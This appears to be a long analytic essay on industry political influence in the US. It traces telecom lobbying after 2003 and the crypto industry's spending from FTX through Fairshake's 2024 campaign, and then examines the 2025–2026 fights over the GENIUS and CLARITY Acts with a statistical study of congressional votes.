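In 2003, the FCC's Republican chairman, Michael Powell, wanted to phase out the platform, but Kevin Martin, a fellow Republican, joined the two Democrats to outvote him. Without the platform, a competitor needed its own switch, and a technician had to move each customer's wire to it by hand. That could make sense for an office with fifty lines but seldom for a household paying $30 a month. AT&T announced in July 2004 that it would stop seeking new residential customers.

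SBC bought AT&T in November 2005 and took its name. Verizon bought MCI, the reorganised WorldCom, two months later. The two largest users of the platform were now part of the companies whose networks they had been leasing.

Lobbying was only part of the reason the regional companies won. The legal dispute was over a phrase in the 1996 Act that required sharing only where a lack of it would "impair" a competitor, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1999 that the FCC interpreted the phrase too loosely. The regional companies would have had a strong case whatever the state of the market. They could also pay for years of litigation, and Verizon's general counsel, William Barr, had been Attorney General under the first President Bush. Their opponents grew weaker as the lawsuits went on. Bankrupt carriers still had lawyers, but creditors controlled their spending, and two of the challengers' trade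 associations merged in 2005.

The challengers included old companies such as AT&T, which had more lobbying experience than almost any other American company and still lost, so age and political skill were not enough. Having local customers mattered more, as Qwest shows. Qwest was a fibre company of the boom that bought the regional company US West in 2000 and went through its own accounting scandal. Unlike WorldCom, it avoided bankruptcy, because US West's millions of local customers kept paying their bills.

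### Whose influence lasted

In 2006, Amazon, eBay, Google and other internet companies asked Congress for a rule, now called net neutrality, against charging websites for faster delivery to customers. The regional telephone companies opposed it. Edward Markey of Massachusetts offered the rule as an amendment to a House bill, and the House rejected the amendment by 269 votes to 152. The Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017) found strong evidence that contributions from the industry influenced the vote. The bill then died in the Senate, so neither side got a law.

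| Measure | Internet and software companies | New telecom carriers | Regional telephone companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Lobbying rose every year after 1998 | Bankruptcy cut off many contributors | Verizon and SBC's successor remained among the largest spenders |
| Access | An investor co-chaired a White House council | An ally in the FCC's 2003 majority | A former Attorney General led Verizon's legal team |
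| Old laws kept | Section 230, the internet tax ban, most lawsuit limits | Lost cheap leasing of networks | Kept the right to sell long-distance calls |
| New laws won | A permanent tax ban | None of importance | Relief from the FCC and the courts, but no new statute |
| Rules blocked | Stopped option expensing in 1994 but not in 2004 | Could not save the platform | Defeated net neutrality in the House in 2006 |

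Section 230 is weaker evidence of lasting influence than its importance suggests, because nobody seriously tried to repeal it after the crash. Congress did not narrow it substantially until 2018, when it removed protection from websites that knowingly helped sex traffickers. Opponents of the internet tax ban were better organised. States and cities wanted the revenue, and because the ban was temporary, they only had to block its renewal. It lapsed for about a month in October 2001 and for about a year in November 2003. Congress renewed it both times and made it permanent in February 2016. The industry's coalition could therefore still win votes when a law needed renewal, as crisis laws would under Romano's proposed sunset clauses.

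Most of the companies behind these results were founded before or after the boom. Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, all founded before 1990, had large profits and did the most to sustain the industry's lobbying. Amazon and eBay were the main companies from the boom that stayed politically active. Most of the 4,800 internet companies that failed had never had a Washington office, which fits the finding by Kerr and colleagues that few companies lobby but those that do rarely stop.

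Google opened its Washington office in 2005, seven years after its founding, and Facebook began only in 2004. Both built large businesses on Section 230, which Congress had written for services such as Prodigy. TechNet also outlived many of the companies it had represented, and in June 2026 it was running advertisements against a plan to extend California's sales tax to software.

Telephone companies continued to outspend computer and internet companies on lobbying for some years. In the first half of 2010, Verizon and AT&T each spent about $9 million, while Microsoft, the leading computer and internet company, spent $3.57 million, according to Internet News' *What are telecom, tech firms spending on lobbying?* The telephone companies also benefited from the ban on taxing internet access, which was passed during the boom. By the time the ban became permanent, most Americans bought their internet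 access from a telephone or cable company.

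## Crypto from the FTX collapse to the 2024 election

When the crypto market crashed in 2022, crypto companies had far less experience in Washington than the telephone companies. That November, the crypto industry's largest political donor, the trading platform FTX, went bankrupt and came under investigation for fraud. A few of the surviving companies then built a new campaign operation, which spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races.

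### What crypto companies sell

A cryptocurrency is a digital token. A network of computers, rather than a bank, keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns each token. Crypto companies issue tokens, lend against them, or run exchanges that charge customers a fee to trade them. The legal question that mattered most to these companies was whether their tokens were securities, the class of investments that includes shares and bonds. Anyone who sells securities to the US public must normally register them with the SEC and publish detailed accounts. An exchange that trades them must register too.

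The test for whether a token is a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a company that sold strips of a Florida orange grove to investors and tended the trees for them. The court called this an investment contract, a kind of security, because the buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's work. Gary Gensler, who became SEC chair in 2021, argued that most tokens met this test, since buyers relied on the company behind a token to raise its price. Crypto companies replied that a token gives its owner no claim on anyone's profits, and that the SEC should write new rules instead of suing under old ones. Many of them preferred to be regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency with little power over ordinary purchases of commodities.

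### Bankman-Fried's coalition

By May 2022, crypto executives had put $20 million into that year's congressional races, according to Fortune (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the largest donor. Roll Call reported that he and other FTX executives gave more than $71 million in the two years before the November 2022 elections. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Bankman-Fried, Political Money, and the Crash of FTX* counted over $89 million in public records going back to 2019, including donations from staff of FTX's sister company, Alameda Research. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later put the total at $93 million, Fortune (2023) reported.

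Journalists often described Bankman-Fried as a Democratic donor. He said afterwards that he had given about as much to Republicans but had hidden those gifts because he did not want to argue with reporters about them. The law professor Torres-Spelliscy recounts in *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* that two of Bankman-Fried's executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to acting as straw donors, people who make a contribution with someone else's money. Hamilton, Ligon and Napolitano (2023) report in *Congress' FTX Problem* that 196 members of the new Congress that met in January 2023 had taken direct contributions from FTX's leaders.

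The donations matched the company's interest in having the CFTC as its regulator. The agriculture committees oversee the CFTC, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking found donations to at least 19 members of the House Agriculture Committee. FTX had also applied to the CFTC to let customers trade futures with borrowed money directly on its platform, without a broker. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency's chairman testified he had met Bankman-Fried ten times about the application.

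FTX backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which would have given the CFTC authority over the everyday trading of crypto commodities. Bankman-Fried donated to both of the bill's sponsors, Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican. CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022) explains that exchanges would have had to register, hold enough money to cover customers' deposits and keep those deposits apart from their own funds. Other crypto companies objected that platforms run by software, with no company in charge of customers' money, could never comply, and that the bill would therefore outlaw FTX's competitors. The Block's *Senators moving forward with SBF-backed bill after FTX collapse* describes the friction this caused between Bankman-Fried and other industry leaders, who later rebuilt the coalition.

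### The crash

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to under $16,000 a year later. The value of all crypto tokens fell from nearly $3 trillion to about $800 billion. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin meant to hold its price at a dollar through trading in a sister token, lost almost all its value, and the two tokens together lost about $40 billion in value. Several crypto lenders froze their customers' accounts that summer and went bankrupt. Shares in Coinbase, the largest US exchange, lost 86% of their value during 2022.

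FTX failed in the week of the midterm elections. After a news report revealed that Alameda's assets consisted largely of a token FTX had created, customers rushed to withdraw their money. Alameda had been using their deposits, so FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. According to *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the failure set off runs on other crypto firms and brought down two banks.

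The collapse of FTX is more clearly linked to the closure of Silvergate than to that of Signature Bank. Crypto companies withdrew more than $8 billion from Silvergate, a California bank that specialised in serving them, in the last three months of 2022, and it announced in March 2023 that it would close. New York officials closed Signature four days later, after depositors panicked over the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology start-ups. Signature had many crypto clients but lent mainly to property owners and businesses. Barney Frank, who co-wrote the Dodd-Frank Act and sat on Signature's board, accused regulators of closing it to send a message against crypto, which they denied.

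Stabenow and Boozman argued that the FTX collapse made their bill more urgent, and they held a hearing on it on December 1. But Flook (2022) reported in *Senate Agriculture Chair Downplays CFTC-Focus of Crypto Bill* that Bankman-Fried's support had become a handicap. Congress never passed the bill. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the donations.

In August 2023 prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of using $100 million of customers' deposits for political donations, according to Quartz. *Cryptobros United* (2024), by the consumer group Public Citizen, notes that prosecutors had dropped a separate campaign finance charge. No jury therefore ruled on whether the donations themselves were illegal. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy that November, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced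 To 25 Years In Prison* lists contributions to candidates of both parties among his uses of customers' money.

Coffee thinks lasting reform needs a clear villain. Bankman-Fried was one, yet Congress passed no law to regulate crypto exchanges after his arrest. Some of the industry's allies in Congress blamed the SEC for not stopping him, although crypto companies had spent years resisting its authority.

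The SEC responded to the crash in court. In January 2023 it sued Gemini, the exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, and the lender Genesis. In June it sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and Coinbase on consecutive days, and in November it sued another exchange, Kraken. It accused Binance of mishandling customers' money. It did not accuse Coinbase of fraud, but argued that at least 13 of the tokens on the platform were securities, so Coinbase was running an unregistered exchange. Coinbase answered that the SEC already understood its business when it let the company go public in 2021. If the SEC won, Coinbase would have to stop trading many of its tokens or rebuild its business under rules designed for shares.

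### Who built and paid for Fairshake

Fairshake, the super PAC at the centre of the new coalition, registered with the government on March 23, 2023, one day after Coinbase disclosed that SEC staff planned to recommend charges against the company. The timing may be a coincidence, since super PACs take time to plan. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who advised Coinbase and later became OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped design the campaign. Fairshake's two affiliates were Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats.

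Three sources gave 83% of the $162 million that Fairshake had raised by the election. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake* (2024), part of researcher and industry critic Molly White's website, traces $46.5 million to Coinbase and its staff, $45 million to Ripple Labs and $44 million to the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The SEC had been suing Ripple, which promotes a token called XRP, since 2020. The Winklevoss twins and Kraken also contributed. A Public Citizen report, read in a copy posted on PMBug, counts eight companies that had given to crypto super PACs by spring 2024, four of which had settled SEC charges or were still fighting them.

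Olson's theory predicts this pattern. Coinbase had enough at stake in one lawsuit to justify paying for a campaign that would also benefit every other crypto company.

Fairshake passed much of the money on to other committees. It gave Defend American Jobs $54.6 million, 92% of what that committee had raised by the election, according to Follow the Crypto's *Defend American Jobs* (2024). It also gave Protect Progress $31.7 million, according to Follow the Crypto's *Protect Progress* (2024). Donors could therefore pay into one fund while voters in each party saw ads from a committee that appeared to be on their side.

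### Why the ads left out crypto

Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) reviewed 59 of the three committees' ads from September and October 2024 and found that none mentioned crypto or blockchain. The ads dealt with inflation, immigration, health care and China. In Nevada, Fairshake spent nearly $2 million supporting Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman who had voted for some of the industry's bills. Angry Bear's *Crypto’s $245 million campaign finance operation filled airwaves with ads* (2024) quotes an ad that praised him for creating union jobs and capping the price of insulin.

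Polls consistently found that most Americans did not care about crypto, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024). Matthew Erickson, a political consultant, told Axios that industries commonly advertise this way because they want their allies to win and do not need to convert voters. In a New Yorker article quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), a former Coinbase employee said Fairshake's aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive", meaning their re-election.

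Fairshake first showed how this worked in California's Senate race. Before the March 2024 primary, it spent $10 million on ads that called Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman and ally of the crypto critic Elizabeth Warren, a fake and a hypocrite. Wall Street On Parade's *Crypto Tries to Recreate the Koch Money Machine to Pack Congress* points out that the ads falsely accused her of taking campaign money from large oil, drug and banking companies. Fairshake did mention crypto in some social media ads aimed at people who owned it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Porter came third and had to leave Congress because she had given up her House seat to run. Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress", The Columbian reported.

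In June Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on the company's blog that candidates had to learn that "it is bad politics to be anti-crypto". The largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been sceptical of the industry. Defend American Jobs spent $40 million on ads for his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, who had worked in the blockchain business. The ads presented Moreno as a defender of Social Security who would lower petrol and grocery prices.

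The three committees also spent on candidates who hardly needed the money. Bloomberg lists $3 million for Jim Justice, a Republican running for the Senate in heavily Republican West Virginia, and $1 million for Shri Thanedar, a Detroit Democrat who won with 68% of the vote. The committees mostly stayed out of the Massachusetts race, where John Deaton, a Republican with an openly pro-crypto platform, lost to Warren by nearly 20 points. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms*, thinks they probably avoided Deaton because their strategy depended on appearing powerful, which required backing winners.

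Some candidates changed position without receiving the committees' support. Sam Brown, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Nevada, added crypto to his list of priorities in late February, after the committees had spent more than $14 million on early races, but they supported neither side in his race. In Michigan, Mike Rogers had said in 2017 that he was no fan of bitcoin but was courting the industry by 2024. Protect Progress still spent $10 million supporting his Democratic opponent, Elissa Slotkin, who had voted for the industry's bills in the House. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Bloomberg that the campaign was really aimed at the candidates, not the voters.

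### What the published totals count

The Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) lists the three committees' independent expenditures, meaning money spent to support or oppose particular candidates. For 2023 and 2024, Fairshake reported $40.7 million, Defend American Jobs $57.8 million and Protect Progress $34.5 million, a total of $133.0 million. Only four super PACs on the list spent more, and each supported Trump or a party's Senate candidates.

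Other published totals measure different things. The total in Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* ends in June 2024. FOX Business' *Crypto industry election spending tallies at least $238M, surpassing traditional giants* and a CNBC report, which survives in a reworded copy on BizFocusHub, give totals for money raised.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $119 million | Public Citizen | Crypto companies' own gifts, almost all to super PACs, up to June 30, 2024 |
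| $130 million | White | The industry's 2024 spending, rounded |
| $133 million | FEC | The three committees' spending for or against candidates |
| $135 million | Bloomberg | An early estimate of spending on more than 50 candidates |
| Close to $200 million | Torres-Spelliscy | Apparently everything Fairshake paid out, including transfers to its affiliates |
| $238 million | FOX Business | Company gifts to super PACs plus industry leaders' donations to candidates |
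| $245 million | CNBC, copied by BizFocusHub | Money raised by all crypto-related committees and groups |

The filings support $133 million as the amount the three committees spent on races. The figure near $200 million matches Fairshake's total payments of $195.8 million, but at least $86 million of that went to its own affiliates, so adding their spending would count that money twice. The two largest totals are reasonable estimates of what the industry gave, but some of that money was still unspent on election day, and Fairshake ended the year with $64 million. None of the totals includes undisclosed spending by non-profit groups such as the Cedar Innovation Foundation, which Coinbase reportedly helped to fund.

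### Did the money change results?

Three days after the November 2024 election, Bloomberg reported that the committees' candidates had won all 48 races decided so far. Armstrong wrote on social media that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But two House members whom Fairshake had supported, Yadira Caraveo of Colorado and Michelle Steel of California, each lost by fewer than 3,000 votes in the final count. Dan Helmer had already lost a Democratic primary in Virginia despite $4 million of support.

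A high success rate is also weak evidence. Torres-Spelliscy reports that 96.6% of incumbents who ran in 2024 won re-election. If all 48 winners had been incumbents with that chance of success, about 46 of them would have won without any help. Several were challengers or ran for open seats, so the comparison is rough. The few expensive races are better evidence, and Follow the Crypto (2024) lists the five largest.

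| Race | Committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $40.1 million for Moreno | Won by 3.6 points |
| Michigan Senate | $10.0 million for Slotkin | Won by 0.3 points |
| California Senate primary | $10.0 million against Porter | Third, 16 points behind second place |
| Arizona Senate | $10.0 million for Ruben Gallego | Won by 2.4 points |
| Virginia 10th District, Democratic primary | $4.0 million for Helmer | Lost by 4 points |

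Porter would probably have lost even without Fairshake's ads. Only the top two candidates advanced to the general election. In a University of California, Berkeley poll, her support rose from 17% to 19% between January and late February, while that of the Republican Steve Garvey doubled from 13% to 27%. Adam Schiff, the leading Democrat, had bought ads presenting Garvey as his main opponent, which helped unite Republicans behind Garvey. Fairshake's ads may have reduced Porter's support late in the race, since she finished with 15%, but she would have needed twice as many votes to overtake Garvey.

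Moreno won Ohio by about 206,000 votes. To decide the race, the crypto ads would have had to move roughly 103,000 people from Brown to Moreno, or one for every $390 spent. The crypto committees accounted for about 8% of the roughly $500 million that all groups spent in Ohio. Trump won the state by 11 points, and Brown did much better than the Democratic presidential candidate, Kamala Harris. Republicans also defeated Democratic senators in Montana and Pennsylvania, neither of which was among the crypto committees' five largest races.

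Two studies of campaign advertising suggest that 103,000 people would be a lot for one group's ads to win over in a race where both sides were already advertising heavily. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on general election choices was zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 and found that it does persuade voters, and that it matters much more in contests for Congress than for president.

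The money is most likely to have mattered in Michigan, where Slotkin won by about 19,000 votes. Protect Progress could have decided that race even if it took $1,000 of advertising to move each voter. But her opponent, Rogers, also wanted the industry's support, so his victory would have done crypto companies little harm. By contrast, the industry spent the most against a hostile committee chairman, who lost in a state that was already moving towards the Republicans.

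The committees spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.5 million against Cori Bush of Missouri in Democratic primaries, according to The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics*. Both lost, but pro-Israel groups had spent far more against them. Members of Congress worried about reelection could not easily tell how much crypto money had contributed to any of these defeats, and that uncertainty helped the industry. "It's not write a check, get a bill," Peter Loge, a former Obama administration adviser, told Bloomberg. He cautioned that campaign spending gets a company meetings and has to continue for years.

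### Prices, courts and Trump

Crypto prices began to recover before most of Fairshake's money arrived. Bitcoin had doubled from its low by the summer of 2023 and traded at about $40,000 that December. Fairshake raised $162 million before the election, but only about $12 million of it before December 2023. Coinbase lost $2.6 billion in 2022 but made $1.2 billion in the first three months of 2024, partly because its own crypto holdings had gained value. It gave Fairshake $25 million that May. Rising prices gave companies the money for political spending that the lawsuits had motivated.

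Some of the industry's political money could have come without a price recovery. Andreessen Horowitz had raised a $4.5 billion crypto fund in May 2022, as the market was collapsing, and had years to invest it. Its founders could probably have afforded their donations even if prices had stayed low. Coinbase and Ripple would have found it harder to donate, and the campaign would have been much smaller without them.

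Court rulings also helped, though less than the industry suggested. In July 2023 a judge held that Ripple had not broken securities law by selling its XRP token to the public through exchanges, but had broken it by selling directly to institutions. That August an appeals court ruled that the SEC had been inconsistent in refusing to let the investment firm Grayscale offer a fund that held bitcoin. In January 2024 the SEC approved several such funds, letting people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account, and bitcoin's price reached a record of about $73,700 in March.

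Other judges sided with the SEC. One rejected the distinction that had helped Ripple, between buyers on exchanges and institutions, and others allowed most of the cases against Coinbase and Binance to go ahead. Both lawsuits were still running on election day. The courts had made crypto easier to buy but had not settled whether most tokens were securities.

Donald Trump, who had called bitcoin a scam in 2021, came to support crypto only after the market had recovered. In May 2024 his campaign began accepting crypto donations, and in July he told a bitcoin conference in Nashville that he would dismiss Gensler and make the United States the world's crypto capital. Fairshake had raised all but about $1 million of its pre-election money by the end of May, and its committees spent nothing on the presidential race, so Trump's change of position explains little of their fundraising success. Ferguson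 and colleagues attribute his change largely to crypto billionaires who supported him early in the campaign.

Trump's victory did more than the committees' ads to remove SEC chair Gensler, the industry's main opponent, because the president chooses the SEC's chair. Coinbase shares rose 31% the day after the election. Bitcoin passed $100,000 for the first time in December, hours after Trump named Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner who had advised crypto companies, to replace Gensler.

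## Crypto's wins and losses in 2025 and 2026

Within months of taking office in January 2025, President Trump gave the crypto industry most of what it wanted from regulators, and in July Congress passed the stablecoin law the industry had sought. The industry then lost its most important bill in the Senate and its most expensive race in the 2026 elections. Crypto prices fell sharply between these wins and losses, but the drop explains little about either defeat.

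### New regulators and dropped lawsuits

Gary Gensler left the SEC on the day of Trump's inauguration, and Paul Atkins took over in April 2025. Trump first chose Brian Quintenz, head of policy at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund, to run the CFTC. The Winklevoss twins lobbied against him, and Trump withdrew the nomination in September. Michael Selig, chief counsel of the SEC's crypto task force, took the job in December.

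The SEC dropped its lawsuits against Coinbase in February 2025, Kraken in March and Binance in May. It said it dropped the Coinbase case to rework its approach to crypto and was not judging the strength of its claims. In August the SEC and Ripple both dropped their appeals. Ripple paid a $125 million penalty for its sales to institutions, but the 2023 ruling that its sales on exchanges had been legal stood. Ferguson and colleagues call the SEC's new policy on crypto "hands off" and note that the administration also closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team.

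Coinbase, Kraken and Ripple had all donated to Fairshake. Binance had not, which suggests that the SEC was changing its policy for the whole industry and not only rewarding donors. But Binance had a different link to the president. Weeks before the SEC dropped its case against Binance, an Abu Dhabi investment firm announced that it would pay for a $2 billion stake in the company with a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns.

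In April 2025 Congress also overturned a tax regulation the industry opposed, which would have made some software-run trading platforms report their customers' sales. Many Democrats voted with the industry, and the measure passed 70 to 28 in the Senate and 292 to 132 in the House.

### The GENIUS Act

A stablecoin issuer takes a customer's dollar, gives the customer a token and invests the dollar. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every token. Executives must certify these reserves each month, and accountants must examine them. Federal agencies supervise the larger issuers, while those with less than $10 billion of tokens may choose a state regulator. Under the Act, these stablecoins are not securities, which settled the industry's old dispute with the SEC for one kind of token.

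The bill bars issuers from paying interest on their tokens. An issuer that sells $10 billion of tokens and puts the money into government debt paying 4% earns $400 million a year and owes its customers none of it. Ferguson and colleagues consider the ban a major reason the main banking groups did not fight the bill, since a token that pays nothing is less likely to draw money out of bank accounts. But the ban did not clearly cover companies linked to an issuer, and one large issuer was soon advertising returns of 10% to customers who lent out their tokens through affiliated but technically separate companies.

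Ferguson and colleagues point out that, as with the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators would settle many details long after the law passed. This time the industry had wanted the law and could use that stage to improve it.

The bill almost failed in May 2025, when the Senate's first vote to take it up over opponents' objections, called a cloture vote, got 48 of the 60 votes needed. Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025) describes Democrats' complaints that the sponsor, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, had not met their demands and that the bill ignored the Trump family's stablecoin business. Ruben Gallego of Arizona opposed the bill on the floor, although he had supported it in committee and crypto super PACs had spent $10 million on his 2024 campaign.

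After further negotiations, 18 Democrats voted to move the bill forward in June. It barred members of Congress and their families, but not the president and his family, from profiting from stablecoins, as Fortune (2025) reported. On July 17, the House passed both the GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on how to regulate crypto trading.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For–against | Democrats in favour |
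|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2025 | Senate | Take up the GENIUS Act | 48–49 | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | Senate | Move the GENIUS Act towards a final vote | 68–30 | 18 |
| July 17, 2025 | House | Pass the GENIUS Act | 308–122 | 102 |
| July 17, 2025 | House | Pass the CLARITY Act | 294–134 | 78 |
| September 15, 2026 | Senate | Take up the CLARITY Act | 49–50 | 0 |

### Did contributions move House Democrats?

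Nearly all House Republicans voted for both bills, but Democrats were divided, so Ferguson and colleagues studied the Democrats in *Move Fast and Break Everything*. They used the votes of 212 members to examine how those who voted yes differed from those who voted no.

The researchers first identified who had given crypto money to whom. Donors report their own employers, and many wealthy donors write "retired" or leave the space blank. The team wrote software that groups all of a donor's contributions, so one accurate entry identifies the industry for all of them. They tested it against donors they had checked by hand, and it rarely merged two different people or missed a record. They found $765 million of crypto money in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 election cycles, counting the last only up to July 2025. For each member of Congress, they counted only direct contributions and advertising for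 or against that member. Super PAC advertising made up about two-thirds of the money in this data.

Their statistical model is a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes vote. If p is the probability that a member votes yes, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a member with a 75% chance has odds of 3. The model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂W + β₃I₁ + β₄I₂ + β₅M

where H is the Hispanic percentage of the district's population, W is the percentage of households with incomes over $200,000, and M is the crypto money the member received, in thousands of dollars. I₁ and I₂ place the member on two ideological scales derived from voting records. Each β is the effect of one factor when the others stay the same.

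All five factors had a statistically significant link to the GENIUS Act vote. Democrats were more likely to vote yes if they were more conservative or came from richer or more Hispanic districts. Ferguson and colleagues had not expected the link to Hispanic districts, and suggest that it reflects a common argument among the bill's supporters that crypto would make it cheaper to send money to relatives abroad. The members' ages, their margins of victory and their districts' votes for president made no difference.

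Each additional $1,000 of crypto money raised the odds of a yes vote on the GENIUS Act by about 0.2%, and each additional percentage point of high-income households raised them by 6.6%. (The paper's main text gives 7.4% instead of 6.6%, but in its table that figure is for the CLARITY Act.) The table below converts the estimates into probabilities for a member who otherwise had an even chance of voting yes.

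| Change | Chance of voting for the GENIUS Act | Chance of voting for the CLARITY Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| $10,000 more crypto money | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| $100,000 more | 55% | 52% |
| $1 million more | 88% | 73% |
| 10 points more high-income households | 65% | 67% |
| 10 points more Hispanic residents | 57% | 57% |

The researchers published their money estimates to only one significant figure, so the true result for $1 million on the GENIUS Act could be anywhere from about 82% to 92%. The link between money and the CLARITY Act vote is weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

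Contributions from the crypto industry cannot explain most of the Democratic support for the GENIUS Act, because most Democrats received too little for the money to have mattered much. More than a fifth received nothing, and over half received less than $10,000. Only about 40 received $100,000 or more. Even if all of them had voted for the bill, about 60 of its 102 Democratic votes would have come from members who had received less. Contributions could have changed the votes of a few members whom super PACs had supported heavily.

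This design cannot prove that the money caused even those votes. Crypto donors may have chosen candidates who already agreed with them, and the ideological scales would not fully capture a member's views on crypto. Some contributions may also have arrived after the votes, since the researchers counted money up to the end of July. In an earlier study of Dodd-Frank, three of the same researchers could follow Democrats who had voted for the law and later voted to weaken it, which let them compare each member's votes over time. In that study, an additional $100,000 raised the odds of a vote to weaken the law by 13.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the crypto study lacks this comparison and that other factors might have influenced the votes.

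The model would also not account for votes cast out of fear. A Democrat who received nothing but voted yes to avoid becoming Fairshake's next target would count in the data as a yes vote without money. The study could therefore understate the industry's influence as easily as overstate it.

Ferguson and colleagues describe the votes of 2025 as a large shift among Democrats. The evidence for this is better for the GENIUS Act than for the CLARITY Act, which received 78 Democratic votes in the House, only seven more than the closest earlier bill received when the House passed it in May 2024.

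### Prices fell while spending rose

Bitcoin reached a record of about $126,000 on October 6, 2025. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and exchanges closed out about $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. By early February 2026 bitcoin had fallen to about $60,000, less than half its peak. Coinbase lost $667 million in the last three months of 2025, mainly because its own crypto holdings had lost value.

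Crypto's political spending rose even as prices fell. White (2026) reported in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that the industry's super PACs had spent $170.5 million on the 2026 elections by election day, up from about $130 million in 2024.

Other totals are higher. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, put the industry's spending at roughly $200 million. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, gave Public Citizen's figure of $206 million. That figure was already public in September, so it must cover more than White's election-day total. It probably counts companies' contributions to political committees, including money not yet spent.

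This growth is weak evidence of how donors behave after a crash, because much of the money was in the bank before prices fell. Fairshake and its affiliates had about $141 million in July 2025 and $193 million the following January. They spent $154.5 million on the 2026 elections. Super PACs keep their money in dollars, so donations made during a boom keep their value when the industry's assets fall. The effect of a crash on political giving may therefore not appear until the next two-year election cycle.

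### How the CLARITY Act stalled

The SEC left open whether most tokens were securities when it dropped its lawsuits. The CLARITY Act would settle this by dividing oversight between the SEC and the CFTC. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the CFTC, a far smaller agency, would get most of the control. Bankman-Fried wanted a similar arrangement in 2022.

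Supporters and opponents disagreed about what the public would gain from the bill. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of Coinbase, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight and that even people who hated crypto should want rules for it. Critics said that the industry preferred the CFTC because it would be a weaker regulator, and that the bill would write lenient rules into law without enough safeguards for customers. Crypto executives denied this.

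Democrats also objected to the president's crypto income. According to the law firm Steptoe, Trump disclosed more than $1.4 billion of income from his family's crypto ventures in 2025. In January 2026 the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its part of the bill with only Republican votes, and Fortune (2026) reported that several Democrats had asked for a rule to stop politicians profiting from crypto. In May the Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 against an amendment that would have barred the president, the vice president and members of Congress from owning crypto businesses, according to Coinspeaker's *Clarity Act News* (2026). Bernie Moreno of Ohio, the industry's favoured candidate in 2024, led the opposition to the amendment.

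Banks had a different complaint, about the "rewards" that exchanges could offer customers. The GENIUS Act stopped issuers from paying interest, but an exchange could take a share of an issuer's earnings and pass it on to customers. In the example above, an issuer earning $400 million a year could pay an exchange $300 million, and the exchange could offer customers 3%. Someone with $10,000 in a bank account that pays almost nothing would gain about $300 a year by moving it. Banks lend out their deposits, and small banks have few other cheap sources of money, so the banks argued that rewards would reduce lending to local businesses and farms. Long (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association asked its members' chief executives to press senators for tighter wording.

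Senate Republican leader John Thune postponed a vote in July. Ron Hammond, head of policy at the crypto firm Wintermute, told Fortune (2026) that Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had instructed his party to campaign on Trump and alleged corruption, and that this made Democrats reluctant to support the bill.

Later that month Republican Senator Thom Tillis and Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego offered a compromise on ethics. They proposed barring federal elected officials and judges from issuing or sponsoring crypto assets. Officials would also have had to sell related investments or put them in a blind trust run by an independent manager. By September 10 the White House had not replied, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026).

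On September 15 the motion to take up the Clarity Act failed 49 to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Davis-Diver reports that three of the Republicans, including Susan Collins of Maine, were worried about lending by community banks. Tillis, the fourth, voted no because a senator on the winning side can ask for another vote later.

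If all four Republicans had voted yes, the bill would still have had only 53 of the 60 votes it needed. So the banks' objections lost the bill a few votes, but Democratic opposition defeated it. The GENIUS Act had recovered within five weeks of a similar defeat because Democrats won enough changes to support it. This time, the main change they wanted required the president to limit his family's business.

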